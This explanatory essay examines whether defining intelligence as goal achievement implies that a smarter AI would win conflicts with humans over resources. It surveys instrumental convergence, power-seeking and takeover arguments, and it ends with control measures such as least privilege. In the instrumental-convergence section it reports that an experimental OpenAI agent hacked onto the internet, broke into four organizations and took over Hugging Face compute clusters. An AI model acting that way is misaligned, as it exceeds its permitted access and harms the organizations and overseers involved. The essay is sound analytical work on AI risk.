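# Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and whether the more intelligent side wins contests over resources

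## The argument from intelligence to winning

Many researchers in artificial intelligence define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, usually across a wide range of situations. Writers on the risks of AI often argue from this definition that a machine more intelligent than people would get its way whenever its goals conflicted with theirs. They usually illustrate this with the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo became the first to beat a world champion at Go, as Hassabis and Manyika (2026) record in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. A Go program beats people because it is better than they are at achieving one goal, winning the game. By the same reasoning, a system that was better than people at achieving goals in general would beat them wherever their goals conflicted.

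The physicist Max Tegmark gave the argument in nearly this form. While machines are fairly dim, writes Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, people need only ask how much trouble the machines can cause. With a superintelligence the position reverses. Since intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, such a system is "by definition" much better at accomplishing its goals than people are at accomplishing theirs, and it "will therefore prevail". Anyone who doubts this can download a chess engine and try to beat it. Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, stretches the comparison to cover everything. In a passage that MIRI's *The Problem* quotes, Russell calls the world a larger chess board, on which machines may one day make better moves than people do. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.)

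Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. Some AI systems will have more of it than people have.
3. The goals of those systems and the goals of people will sometimes require the same resources.
4. In such conflicts the more intelligent side reliably wins.

It isn't obvious that the last step follows from the others, though Tegmark's "therefore" implies that it does. Step 1 defines a word and step 2 compares two parties, while step 4 predicts how fights between them end. The dispute is over whether a definition and a comparison can support that prediction.

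People who argue about AI rarely lay out their steps like this. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument left at least one premise unstated. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual premises, but left about 40% of their definitions and a third of their causal claims implicit. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the argument above begins with a definition and ends with a causal claim, so there is a fair risk that people won't examine it.

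Step 2 is a forecast. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and states that AI researchers now anticipate it. One reason to expect that AI won't stop at the human level is that, by MIRI's figures, transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Chess and Go programs already outperform people at a single task, but the argument requires a system that does so at nearly all cognitive tasks.

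### Agents, goals and contests

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions. A driver who checks the traffic and picks a route is an agent, and so is a firm or a program. A goal is an outcome that the agent's choices work toward, such as reaching the airport before a flight leaves. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings. MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, the top chess program, which changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it and never goes easy on anyone. We can predict that Stockfish will keep trying to win without assuming that it feels a desire to.

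A resource is anything limited that helps an agent reach a goal, such as the fuel in a driver's tank. Agents are in a contest when they want the same limited thing and one side's gain is at least partly the other's loss, as when two drivers spot the last parking space. A zero-sum game is a stricter case in which whatever one side gains the other loses, such as a ten-dollar bet between two friends on a football match. The contest for the parking space is not zero-sum, because a collision would leave both drivers worse off. Wars and lawsuits can also leave both sides worse off, while Go is zero-sum.

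Besides Go, writers who make the argument nearly always use animals as an example. In this comparison, a future AI would be to people what people are to chimpanzees. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) points out that chimpanzees are stronger and faster than people, yet people hold the power, which it attributes to intelligence, learning and coordination. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* adds that humans would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees banded together and matched us in number. In the 2026 Democracy Now! interview *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark invites the audience to visit a zoo and notice which species is in the cages.

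### Why the goals might require the same things

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful, including money, energy, computing power and their own survival. For example, a program that plays Go and a family that heats its house have goals that don't conflict, but both need electricity. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for the thesis in a 2008 essay, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it. Tegmark illustrates it with a robot in a computer game whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. A robot that runs into a bomb can't save any more sheep, so avoiding bombs serves its goal, as does picking up a potion for speed and a gun to use against the wolf. In Tegmark's extreme case, a superintelligence whose only goal is to play Go as well as possible would have reason to turn the solar system into a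 computer.

There is now a small real example. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that an experimental OpenAI agent worked on a task for four and a half days in 2026, hacked its way onto the open internet, and then broke into four other organizations. At one of them, the AI company Hugging Face, it took over several computer clusters to help it finish the task.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that considerations like these are enough to support arguments for AI catastrophe. The paper distinguishes three claims. The first is that certain things, including power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The catastrophe argument needs the third and strongest claim, that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower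 humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

Defenders of the catastrophic version often argue that training will give AI systems badly wrong goals. Thorstad replies that the known examples involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that was trained to open chests with keys and ended up hoarding the keys, and that language models understand what people mean far better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up research on a cancer cure, and the model refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to how it will act in the middle of a long task. MIRI notes more generally that a system can pass an ethics test without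 having human values. The OpenAI agent's break-in is better evidence of how models act, and it counts against Thorstad's reply, though it was nowhere near catastrophic.

Other defenders have tried to prove the thesis mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) imagine an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut itself down permanently. Shutdown is a single state, and each room contains several. If the agent's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favor entering the larger room as favor shutting down. The result holds generally for choices that keep more options open. Thorstad accepts the theorem but argues that it reveals little about an agent that people have trained with some care, because an agent acts on the rewards it has. Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in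 which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, at least as many shuffles favor entering Dreamland as favor entering either room. If agents really would go there, designers could easily solve the problem by giving them a Dreamland to enter. If a sensible agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, then the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior.

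Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. Tarsney concludes that the thesis has at least some truth but may be of little use for prediction, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Step 3 therefore depends partly on step 4, because the better an agent's chances of winning, the more confidently one can expect it to compete.

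The claim Thorstad discusses, that a wide range of agents would seek to disempower humanity, seems to me too broad to be established by simple examples about sheep, keys and stolen computing time.

Thorstad is right that the examples of sheep, keys and stolen computing time do not establish that a wide range of agents would seek to disempower humanity. But a conflict over resources can arise without any such aim, as when two firms bid for the same electricity. If an AI system and a group of people need the same resource, the remaining question is which of them would get it.

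### Three strengths of the conclusion

Writers who accept step 4 do not all mean the same thing by it. Let *p*(*g*, *c*) be the chance that the more intelligent side wins when it leads by a gap *g* in circumstances *c*, where the circumstances include each side's resources, allies and information. Then step 4 could mean any of the following:

- Intelligence helps. In fixed circumstances, *p* rises as *g* rises.
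- The more intelligent side usually wins. Averaged over the conflicts that actually arise, *p* is well above one half.
- The more intelligent side wins almost regardless of circumstances. Once *g* is large enough, *p* is close to 1 for nearly every *c*.

It is hard to deny that intelligence helps, but this implies little about who wins. A better lawyer might raise a client's chances from 2% to 5%, and the client would still probably lose. AISafety.info starts from this modest claim, that intelligence "confers a kind of power", and then describes how the outcome depends on the gap in power between AI and people. A weak AI might obey people, one roughly as powerful as people might trade with them, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control and could well succeed.

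Tegmark remarked at the zoo that the smarter species "tends to" dominate, meaning that the more intelligent side usually wins. The essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* makes a similarly qualified claim, that the agents with the greatest ability to achieve goals, all things considered, are the most likely to shape the future. Whether such a claim is true depends on which conflicts occur. Even if intelligence helps, the more intelligent side might not usually win if its opponents generally started with far more money or territory. If the smarter side was generally the richer one, it could usually win even when intelligence contributed little, so a long record of victories would not show what caused them.

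The boldest reading has many defenders, including Tegmark's 2017 excerpt and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's sixth chapter and its accompanying web page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, are both titled "We'd Lose". MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. Each week would give them about two hundred years of thought, and they would beat us for the same reason a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time however fast one thinks, but it expects such minds to find ways of testing less. The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* goes further, arguing that a slight but consistent edge in decisions is enough,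 because intelligence is the capacity to choose what happens despite opposition.

The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) treats the danger as serious, but its argument depends on circumstances. It calls intelligence an "awesome advantage" when it compounds over enough time and space, and cites human control over lions. It then grants that a single human among lions, with no materials for making tools, would die. It argues that a superintelligence would be better placed than that human because it could use all of human civilization and technology. That may well be true, but it is a claim about *c*. It defends the prediction by describing favorable circumstances, and someone who controls what an AI system can reach has some control over those circumstances.

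In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject any direct inference from advanced intelligence to human extinction. They list autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards, alongside capability, as conditions for an AI system to cause a catastrophe on its own. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book likewise includes whether a misaligned AI would succeed against humanity among the questions the book leaves open.

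Predicting outright that humanity would lose to a more intelligent opponent requires assuming that the more intelligent side wins in almost any circumstances. An argument for caution needs only the weaker premise that intelligence helps enough to make defeat a serious possibility, along with the premise that defeat would be permanent.

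## How intelligence is defined and measured as goal achievement

The argument that a more intelligent machine would win starts from a definition of intelligence, which researchers have stated in several ways. Every version connects intelligence with achieving goals, but they differ over whether luck counts, how wide a range of tasks an agent must handle, and whether an agent gets credit for results it owes to money or computing power. One agent can therefore be more intelligent than another under one version and less intelligent under another.

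### From McCarthy to Tegmark

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". For someone buying a house, that part includes judging prices and planning a bid, but not having money. A richer buyer who outbids someone with a better knowledge of the market has the greater ability to get the house, but may well be worse at both of those tasks.

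McCarthy's wording supports an ability-based reading of the definition, in which intelligence includes only the thinking that contributes to achievement, not wealth, strength or position. Without that qualification, one can also read the definition as result-based, measuring how much an agent achieves by any means. Critics object that this confuses intelligence with power. A result-based measure also depends heavily on which results one counts. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if the number of offspring were the test of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

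Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wrote what is now the best-known version. They looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their version adds the requirement that the agent can succeed in many environments. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. AI systems have since become much broader. Four researchers argue in a *Nature* commentary, reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. A statement that 52 experts signed describes intelligence as a set of mental abilities, such as reasoning, planning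 and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter don't list abilities. They treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, which might include some that people don't have.

Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* defines machines as intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. This definition doesn't require breadth, but the word "expect" rules out luck. Legg and Hutter show why that's necessary with an example in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible person has learned to answer yes, but this time the man will shoot anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer no and survive. Legg and Hutter maintain that yes was still the more intelligent answer, because it was more likely to succeed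 given what the player knew. So two of the main definitions allow that the more intelligent agent will sometimes lose.

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, similar to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's earlier phrase about achieving complex goals in complex environments. The word "complex" excludes trivial achievements but doesn't provide a way to compare agents that are good at different things. Tegmark accepts this and argues that there is no sensible answer to whether a program that only plays chess is more intelligent than one that only plays Go. A third program would be more intelligent than both if it were at least as good as they are at every goal and better at one.

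This can almost never happen if "every goal" is taken literally. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment a computer could simulate and better in some. If two agents behave differently, at some point they face the same situation and choose different actions. We can always write an environment that leads up to that situation, then gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and nothing for the other's. So for any rival that behaves differently, there is some environment in which an agent beats it. To call one agent more intelligent in general, we have to leave some environments out or decide how much each one counts.

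### When a system has a goal

All of these versions assume that the agent has goals, and it isn't obvious what that means for a machine. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards), proposed an answer in a 2016 essay, adapting it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As Matuschak summarizes it in *Rich Sutton*, a goal-seeking system is one that we understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. On this view, whether a system has a goal depends on the relation between the system and someone observing it. A person living in a house understands the thermostat best by supposing that it is trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

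On this view, a system needs very little to have a goal. A thermostat has one, but it has hardly any intelligence because it can do only one thing in one kind of setting. A chess program such as Stockfish has a goal much more clearly, since even its programmers would usually predict its moves better by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its code.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object in *Open Ended Intelligence* that this approach starts too late, because general intelligence begins with forming or identifying problems, and an agent with a well-defined goal already has one to solve. They also argue that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents whose goals take shape as they interact. That seems overstated to me, since Legg and Hutter's environments can include an opponent that runs any program, including one that learns. But Legg and Hutter do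 evaluate a single agent against a fixed standard of success. Two firms that start as competitors and then decide to merge don't fit that scheme well, because what counts as success has changed for both of them.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter express their definition mathematically using the framework of reinforcement learning. An agent repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, so one can set it any task by choosing what earns reward. In *Reward Is Enough*, the subject of AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton and three coauthors later proposed the bolder hypothesis that maximizing total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and the abilities that go with it.

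Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. Each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and an intelligent player will notice this and switch to guessing two heads.

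The formula adds up an agent's success over all such environments:

Intelligence(*A*) = Σ 2^(−K(*m*)) × V(*A*, *m*)

- *A* is the agent and *m* is an environment, such as the coin game or chess against a particular opponent.
- Σ means "add up over every environment *m*". Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
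- V(*A*, *m*) is the expected reward: the total that agent *A* would collect in environment *m*, averaged over chance events such as coin tosses. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(*m*) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the string itself will do.
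- 2^(−K(*m*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits a weight of about one in a million.

Simple environments get more weight for two reasons. The first is that there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight if the total is to stay finite. The second is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula with fourth powers also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next one. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason this way to score higher, so they give more weight to environments where such reasoning succeeds.

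The weights can have surprising effects. Suppose there were only two environments, a puzzle of 3 bits and a trading game of 10 bits, and two programs, Solver and Trader.

| | Reward in the puzzle (weight 1/8) | Reward in the trading game (weight 1/1,024) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 |
| Trader | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.063 |

Solver scores much higher, though it does far worse at trading. Legg and Hutter accept results of this kind. They compare Deep Blue with a very basic learning program, which keeps a table of what it has seen, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward. This program scores higher because it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess. The basic program would still lose to Deep Blue at chess, so a higher score on this measure doesn't mean an agent would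 win a particular contest.

Others have criticized the weights. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) notes that they may favor the simplest tasks too heavily. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard points out that all environments above some level of complexity together count for less than a single simple one. When we judge people, though, we are more impressed by those who solve hard problems. Hibbard also objects that the formula counts rewards from the first step, whereas we normally give people time to learn before judging them.

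### Why the score depends on the choice of programming language

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Finding K for an environment requires finding the shortest program that describes it, which no general method can do, partly because no general method can tell which of the shorter programs would run forever. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and present the formula as a definition, not a test.

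One can still estimate universal intelligence. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in a language with a handful of symbols and treated each program as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight. They stopped any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one cycle, though about 90% stayed within that limit, and scored an agent by its average reward.

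A deeper difficulty would remain even with better estimates, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call this language the reference machine, since in theory it is a simple idealized computer. Switching to another language changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can always put a translator at the front of the program. This makes little difference to very complex objects, but a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of a million, and the weights decide the ranking.

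Leike and Hutter showed how serious this problem can be, using the example of AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it needs unlimited computation, but it gets the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's formula if both use the same reference machine.

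An environment can be set up so that the first action determines all later rewards. The original AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever, which they call heaven. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. With a similar construction, they found reference machines on which an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown that it is biased unless one restricts the choice of reference machine.

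One objection is that nobody would choose such a peculiar machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural, and one serious attempt failed because the quantity it relied on turned out not to exist. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and for practical purposes they may be right. Legg and Veness expect the choice to affect the results of a real test, but not so much as to make the test useless. For example, a language built around lists would favor agents that are good with lists.

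Their most useful suggestion for predicting contests is to choose a machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge is weighted by the chance of meeting it. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates why with a car driven by AIXI. You would not want to ride in it, because AIXI would begin with no knowledge of roads or of anything else on Earth. Google's self-driving system would drive much better, though it would do worse than AIXI in most environments unrelated to driving. So a measure that averages over all conceivable worlds is a poor guide to which system would do better in ours.

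Another option is to compare agents without giving each one a single number. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats two agents as candidates in an election, where each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward there. This avoids adding rewards together, but it still needs a rule for deciding an election with infinitely many votes. The paper also proves that no single environment is a good measure by itself, which is a formal version of the complaint about chess programs.

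### Optimization in bits, and the cost of resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different unit in the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. List the possible outcomes and rank them by how much the agent prefers them. Then find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent actually got. The smaller the share, the more the agent has steered events toward its goal:

Bits of optimization = log₂(1 / share)

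Suppose a tenant can choose among 1,024 apartments and ends up with the best one. Only 1 in 1,024 apartments is that good, and 1,024 is 2 to the 10th power, so the tenant has achieved 10 bits. An apartment that just makes the top quarter would count as 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of apartments that are at least as good as the one chosen.

The number of bits depends on which outcomes are counted as possible, and the measure doesn't specify this. Legg and Hutter's score also depends on a choice that its definition leaves open. If the list also included 1,024 ruined apartments that no one would live in, the same tenant would get 11 bits for the same choice. A tenant who chose blindly from the original list would get 10 bits about once in a thousand tries, so one success is weak evidence of ability.

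An agent can also get bits by sheer effort. A tenant whose only skill is recognizing a nicer apartment on seeing it could visit about a thousand at random and take the best, which would typically give about 10 bits. One more bit would take roughly twice as many visits. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky therefore suggests dividing an agent's optimization by the resources it used. A tenant who found an equally good apartment after five visits would get 2 bits per visit, and the thousand-visit tenant about 0.01. Yudkowsky also requires intelligence to work across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

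Legg and Hutter reject this kind of adjustment. They considered several definitions that mention limited resources, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. They argue that a definition needn't mention limits on computing if those limits are unavoidable, and shouldn't if they are avoidable. Someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they say, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They even accept that a machine that merely looked up its answers in an impossibly large table would be intelligent if it performed well enough.

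The disagreement is over which quantity should be called intelligence, not whether efficiency matters. They write that getting the most intelligence per unit of computation is a key goal of AI research, and their formula already gives higher scores to agents that learn from little data.

Efficiency and total performance both help predict a contest. If two agents have the same resources, the more efficient one should do better. But if one has a thousand times more computing power, its total performance matters more than its efficiency. Legg and Hutter's formula places every agent in the same environments from the same starting position, so no agent begins with more money or land than another, but it sets no limit on the computation inside the agent. It is therefore ability-based with respect to wealth and position, but result-based with respect to computing power.

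### Hibbard's prediction contests

Bill Hibbard's 2011 measure replaces the average over environments with a series of opponents in the game of matching pennies. In each round, two players simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The predictor wins if the digits match; otherwise, the evader wins. A predictor beats an evader if it wins every round after some finite number of rounds.

In the simpler version of the measure, Hibbard ranks evaders by memory size, measured as the number of internal states they can be in. A predictor's intelligence is the largest number *m* such that it beats every evader with up to *m* states. If two predictors reach the same level, the one that needs fewer rounds to get there ranks higher. This answers both of Hibbard's objections to Legg and Hutter, since harder opponents count for more and losses in the early rounds don't lower a predictor's level.

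At the lowest level, an evader has one state and therefore no memory, so its next digit can depend only on the predictor's last guess. There are four such evaders: one always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the last guess, and one plays its opposite. A predictor can list these four rules in that order, guess according to the first remaining rule, and cross off any rule that gives a wrong digit.

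Suppose the evader always plays the opposite of the predictor's previous guess, and both sides treat the guess before the first round as 0. In round one the predictor guesses 0 and the evader plays 1, which eliminates "always 0" and "copy". In round two the predictor correctly guesses 1. In round three it guesses 1 again, but the evader plays 0, which eliminates "always 1". Only the evader's actual rule remains, so the predictor wins every round from the fourth onward.

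Hibbard proves that, for any *m*, the same method produces a predictor that beats all evaders with up to *m* states. But an evader with enough memory can beat that predictor by simulating it and playing the opposite of its next guess. Any real predictor therefore has a limit, and Hibbard concludes that the quantity of computing resources is an important part of intelligence on this measure.

Even here, a higher level doesn't guarantee a better result against each opponent. Adding a single ten-state evader to a level 3 predictor's list might let it beat that evader, while a level 5 predictor without that evader on its list loses. The level depends on beating every evader up to a certain size, so isolated wins against larger ones don't raise it.

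Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, study the other version of the measure, which ranks evaders by how fast their computing time grows as the game goes on. They prove that no procedure can calculate a predictor's level in that version, or even tell in every case which of two predictors ranks higher. To apply the measure to a general AI system, they suggest telling the system to play as the predictor and watching how it does. They admit that one could just as well tell it to play chess and use its rating. A system might be very good at predicting digits and poor at other things. They prefer prediction partly because it has no ceiling, since for any predictor one can make another that beats all the same evaders and at least one more.

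*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes a test closer to an ordinary tournament. Agents play many games written in a common language, and the test ranks them by their results against each other when a game has more than one player. This measures intelligence more broadly than matching pennies does, but the ranking is relative, so a new competitor can change it.

### Definitions that put learning first

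Some researchers think this approach puts too much emphasis on success. Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An emergency room doctor, for example, has to decide before all the test results are in, without time to consider every diagnosis, and has to learn from how the last patient did. By this definition, AIXI would be a poor model of intelligence however much reward it collected, because it has unlimited computation. A chess program that never changed with experience would not count as intelligent either, even if it won many games.

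Wang's definition captures something that the goal-achievement definition misses, since we often call people intelligent when they manage well despite knowing little. But an agent that adapts constantly and still fails at everything is hard to call intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of the definition but suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring it closer to how we talk about animals and human experts.

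François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Comparing two systems therefore requires accounting for how much each knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Chollet argues that skill alone is misleading, because a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet's test consists of puzzles with colored grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

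Chollet's measure differs from Legg and Hutter's partly in degree, since their formula also favors quick learners. But Chollet's measure can rank an agent with worse results above one with better results. Suppose one chess player reaches a certain rating after 200 games and another needs 20,000. By Chollet's definition, the first player is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. A match between them would still be even, and if the second player had played 40,000 games, the first would probably lose.

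## Whether the conclusion is true by definition

Whether the more intelligent side wins by definition, as Tegmark's argument implies, depends on how one reads the definition.

On the result-based reading, which counts achievement by any means, "the more intelligent side wins" means little more than that the side better at getting what it wants gets what it wants. Suppose two firms bid for the electricity from a new power station. One has better analysts, the other has a richer owner, and the richer firm wins. Most people would say that the less intelligent bidder won, but on this reading the richer firm was more intelligent because it got the electricity. No outcome could count against the claim, and it's useless to anyone deciding which firm to back, because nobody can say which is more intelligent until the auction is over.

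On the ability-based reading, intelligence covers only the thinking that goes into the bid, such as estimating what the electricity is worth and guessing what the rival will offer. An investor could judge this beforehand by checking the analysts' past forecasts. The claim that the more intelligent firm wins could then be false, as it is in this example, so anyone who makes it needs evidence.

So the conclusion is either nearly certain but almost uninformative, or informative but unproved, depending on whether intelligence means results or ability. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the evidence for step 2, that AI systems will be more intelligent than people, comes mostly from tests of ability such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. Beating every person on these tests doesn't show that a system could achieve more than a government with an army and a tax system, so the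 scores don't establish step 2 if intelligence means results. They may well establish it if intelligence means ability, but then step 4 no longer follows from the definition.

Results can be misleading about intelligence even when nobody is competing. Guan's student thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, mentions someone who makes a lot of money because house prices happen to rise in the neighborhood. We learn nothing from that gain about how well the person thinks.

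### Stalin and the physicists

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts being asked what intelligence was. He gave the usual answer, the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel admitted that he had basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

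Even if the definition requires a "wide range" of goals, it still counts Stalin's power as intelligence, because he could have a canal dug, an opera banned or a rival shot. To avoid this, the definition needs a rule that excludes the resources he commanded. McCarthy's definition and Legg and Hutter's formula both have such a rule, so under either one, Stalin's intelligence would depend on what he could achieve starting without the Soviet state.

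A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* proposes telling intelligence from wealth by moving the agent to new surroundings and seeing what changes. Stalin in a foreign village where nobody had heard of him would have no secret police, but would be as cunning as before. The commenter adds that the boundary can be unclear, for instance if someone can think clearly only after eating a certain food. It is very unclear for AI systems, because a model running on ten thousand rented chips will think much less if their owner takes most of them back. We can count the chips as part of the agent or as part of its wealth, but we have to decide which before comparing the agent with anyone else.

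Patel considers retreating to something like the ability-based reading and defining intelligence as skill at handling abstract concepts, but objects that the most powerful people don't have the most of this skill, remarking that "the physicists are not running the world". Patel guesses that extreme power may be even less correlated with this kind of intelligence than with height, and thinks that power comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Patel grants that a digital mind could have Trump's skills, but argues that training AI systems to be good at tasks like coding isn't a reliable way to produce them.

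Several readers replied that this underrates intelligence. One pointed out that power can depend strongly on intelligence even if the most powerful person isn't the most intelligent, because charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter. Professional basketball players, for example, are far taller than average, even though the tallest player is seldom the best. The same reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Another argued that people are all about equally intelligent compared with a superintelligence, so comparing presidents with physicists is the wrong test, and comparing people with lions might be a better one.

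These replies are right about what Patel's examples can prove. The examples refute the idea that the more intelligent person ends up with more power by definition, and they make it doubtful that this usually happens among people, but they are weak evidence about much larger gaps in intelligence. Comparisons with lions don't settle the matter either, since people differ from lions in many ways besides intelligence, including their hands, their language and the number who cooperate.

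In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens answers Patel differently, saying that powerful people do acquire as much intelligence as they can, by hiring the physicists. That is a good reason to think intelligence is useful for power, but it also shows that the people with the intelligence need not be the ones with the power. A government can employ thousands of people who are better at physics than any minister, and the ministers still decide what to build.

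### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replace the word "intelligence" with two concepts, capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They point out that people today differ very little in biology from their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because their knowledge and technology have changed. If we called this growth in power an increase in intelligence, we would be using the result-based reading, and we would lose the explanation of how it happened.

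They then describe the worry about AI as a causal chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which leaves two ways to prevent that loss of control. People can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, or try to ensure that powerful systems don't act against human interests, which is the aim of alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who worry about superintelligence have mostly given up on limiting power and rely on alignment, while they themselves do the opposite. They recommend measures such as monitoring, audits and the security principle of "least privilege", which means giving each system only the access its task requires. For example, an AI system that pays a company's invoices would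 have access to only one account, with a spending limit, regardless of how intelligent the system was.

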